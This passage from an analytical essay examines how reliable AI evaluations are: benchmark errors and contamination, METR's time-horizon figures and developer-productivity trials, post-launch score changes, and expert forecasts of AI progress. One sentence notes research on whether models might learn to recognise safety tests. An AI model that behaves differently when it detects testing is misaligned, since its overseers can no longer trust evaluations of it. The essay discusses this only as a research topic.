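Here the two kinds of error nearly cancelled at first, so correcting only one made the score less accurate. A critic who checked only successes would skew it in the other direction.

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores rather than raising them, and advised other developers to stop reporting theirs. It also looked for contamination, which makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one included details remembered from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that its own model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some of the original problems or solutions. The engineers examined only problems that a model often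 failed, but OpenAI's whole investigation covered errors that make scores too low and errors that make them too high, except for tests that accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

People with opposing motives can correct each other's mistakes by checking in this way. If a developer publishes the false failures it finds and a critic publishes the false successes, anyone can apply both corrections and get 80%. Both sides need access to the answers and enough money to examine them. In the invented publishing example, a second biased group cannot restore the missing results, because they stay hidden.

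### Failure as reassurance and as a warning

Some findings of failure can seem reassuring. Someone who reads that a model cannot reason might assume that it cannot plan a crime or deceive its operators. They might then prepare too late for stronger systems, as Bowman feared. Marcus agrees that language models reason badly but is not reassured. In his essay on Apple's puzzles, he doubts that anyone can make AI safe without making it reliable, and says he would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that fails at arithmetic.

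How dangerous an unreliable model is depends on who suffers from its mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at breaking into a computer only 5% of the time. An attacker who can easily make 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If a hospital uses a model that is right 95% of the time for 1,000 decisions, about 50 will be wrong, and some of those could injure patients. Both models could cause harm, even though the attacker's would score much lower on a test. A limitation paper therefore offers reassurance only about dangers that require the model to succeed reliably.

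The same researchers may report both limits and dangers. Wei and colleagues presented emergence as both a promise and a warning, and the group that described the reversal curse was studying whether models might learn to recognise safety tests. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has published some of the best-known evidence that AI is advancing quickly, and also a well-known finding that AI slowed people down.

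METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such figures interest both investors who hope models can replace labour and safety researchers who worry about what models might do unsupervised.

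METR's other finding came from a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on tasks from open-source projects they already knew, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had thought AI was making them faster.

The two findings are compatible. A time horizon measures whether a model can complete a task alone, while the trial measured whether a model helped an expert who already knew the software and might have to check or repair what the model wrote. A model could pass many self-contained tests and still slow that expert down.

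Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out no effect.

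METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

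Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were sharing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost while leaving out the uncertainty and METR's warning. So by 2026 people could use METR's trials to argue either that AI tools speed developers up or that they slow them down. Someone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools is making the mistake Bowman criticised in 2021.

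In a survey, METR (2026) found that people typically believed AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged the effect. If so, the trial's negative finding had made them more cautious, though the survey can't show whether their lower estimates were more accurate.

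METR's record is some evidence that organisations worried about AI also publish results that aren't alarming. But METR is only one organisation, and the fact that it published both findings doesn't show which one other people preferred to repeat.

### Limitation papers as a correction to company claims

Even if critics sometimes exaggerate, one could defend limitation papers as a necessary correction, because the companies selling models have more money and can reach more people. Marcus warns that a model's success on easy tests, such as the Tower of Hanoi with four discs, may mislead a business into thinking the model has learned a general solution. A limitation paper that reports results with eight discs could prevent an expensive mistake.

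Testing the newest models has become expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning with each of two harnesses, and the twelve runs had listed costs totaling about $360,000. Few university groups could pay that much to check a claim. Publishing a striking failure was once cheap, but now perhaps only companies and well-funded institutes, for the most part, can afford to test a leading model thoroughly.

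Companies also control what readers see first. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the games. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five scores after the launch. Astra's reported hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies AI training data, told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Most readers would not have noticed the changes without a journalist's check.

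The invented publishing example shows how much this defence can justify. If success papers outnumber limitation papers by three to one, adding limitation papers until the numbers are equal moves the average from 0.76 to the true value of 0. But the added papers are still wrong by about 1.5 on average, and a careful study that reported an effect near 0 would tell its readers more. The defence is therefore a good reason to publish and publicise sound findings of failure, but not exaggerated ones, which also give companies an easy reason to dismiss their critics.

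It also assumes that company publicity leaves people expecting too much. Forecasts provide a partial check, because they record what people expected before the results arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their forecasts from late 2025 for a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

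That result looks less dramatic in whole numbers. A reader commented under the post that there were only 15 problems, so 33% means five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. But the result is consistent with an earlier study, in which the institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering maths, general knowledge and reading.

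The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts could still be right, but their median forecast allowed for only 18 more minutes of progress in more than seven months.

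Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress, and that experts had too, though by less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Todd calls this a small error, although the upper end is three times as long as promised. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the conclusion suits him, but he reports that his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

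Some forecasters did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but expected too little revenue growth and too much public attention to AI. People who volunteer to forecast AI may follow it unusually closely, so they may not represent experts in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not identify a cause for the low forecasts. Limitation papers are one possibility, but there are several others. Experts may be cautious because earlier predictions about AI failed, or they may extend past trends in a straight line when progress is speeding up. The public's forecasts are also weak evidence against limitation papers being the main cause. The median member of the public expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. If reading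 limitation papers were the main cause, we would expect experts, who presumably read more of them, to forecast the latest date. However, the public may have absorbed the same message from headlines, and it differs from experts in many other ways.

Low forecasts of benchmark scores don't show that people underestimate how useful AI is. A model can beat every forecast on programming problems in the same year that it slows down experienced programmers. Company publicity could lead people to overestimate how much AI will help at work while experts underestimate its progress on tests. To find out whether limitation papers affect these expectations, researchers could randomly assign forecasters to read sound papers about failures, sound papers about successes, or neither, then ask each group to predict test scores and results at work.
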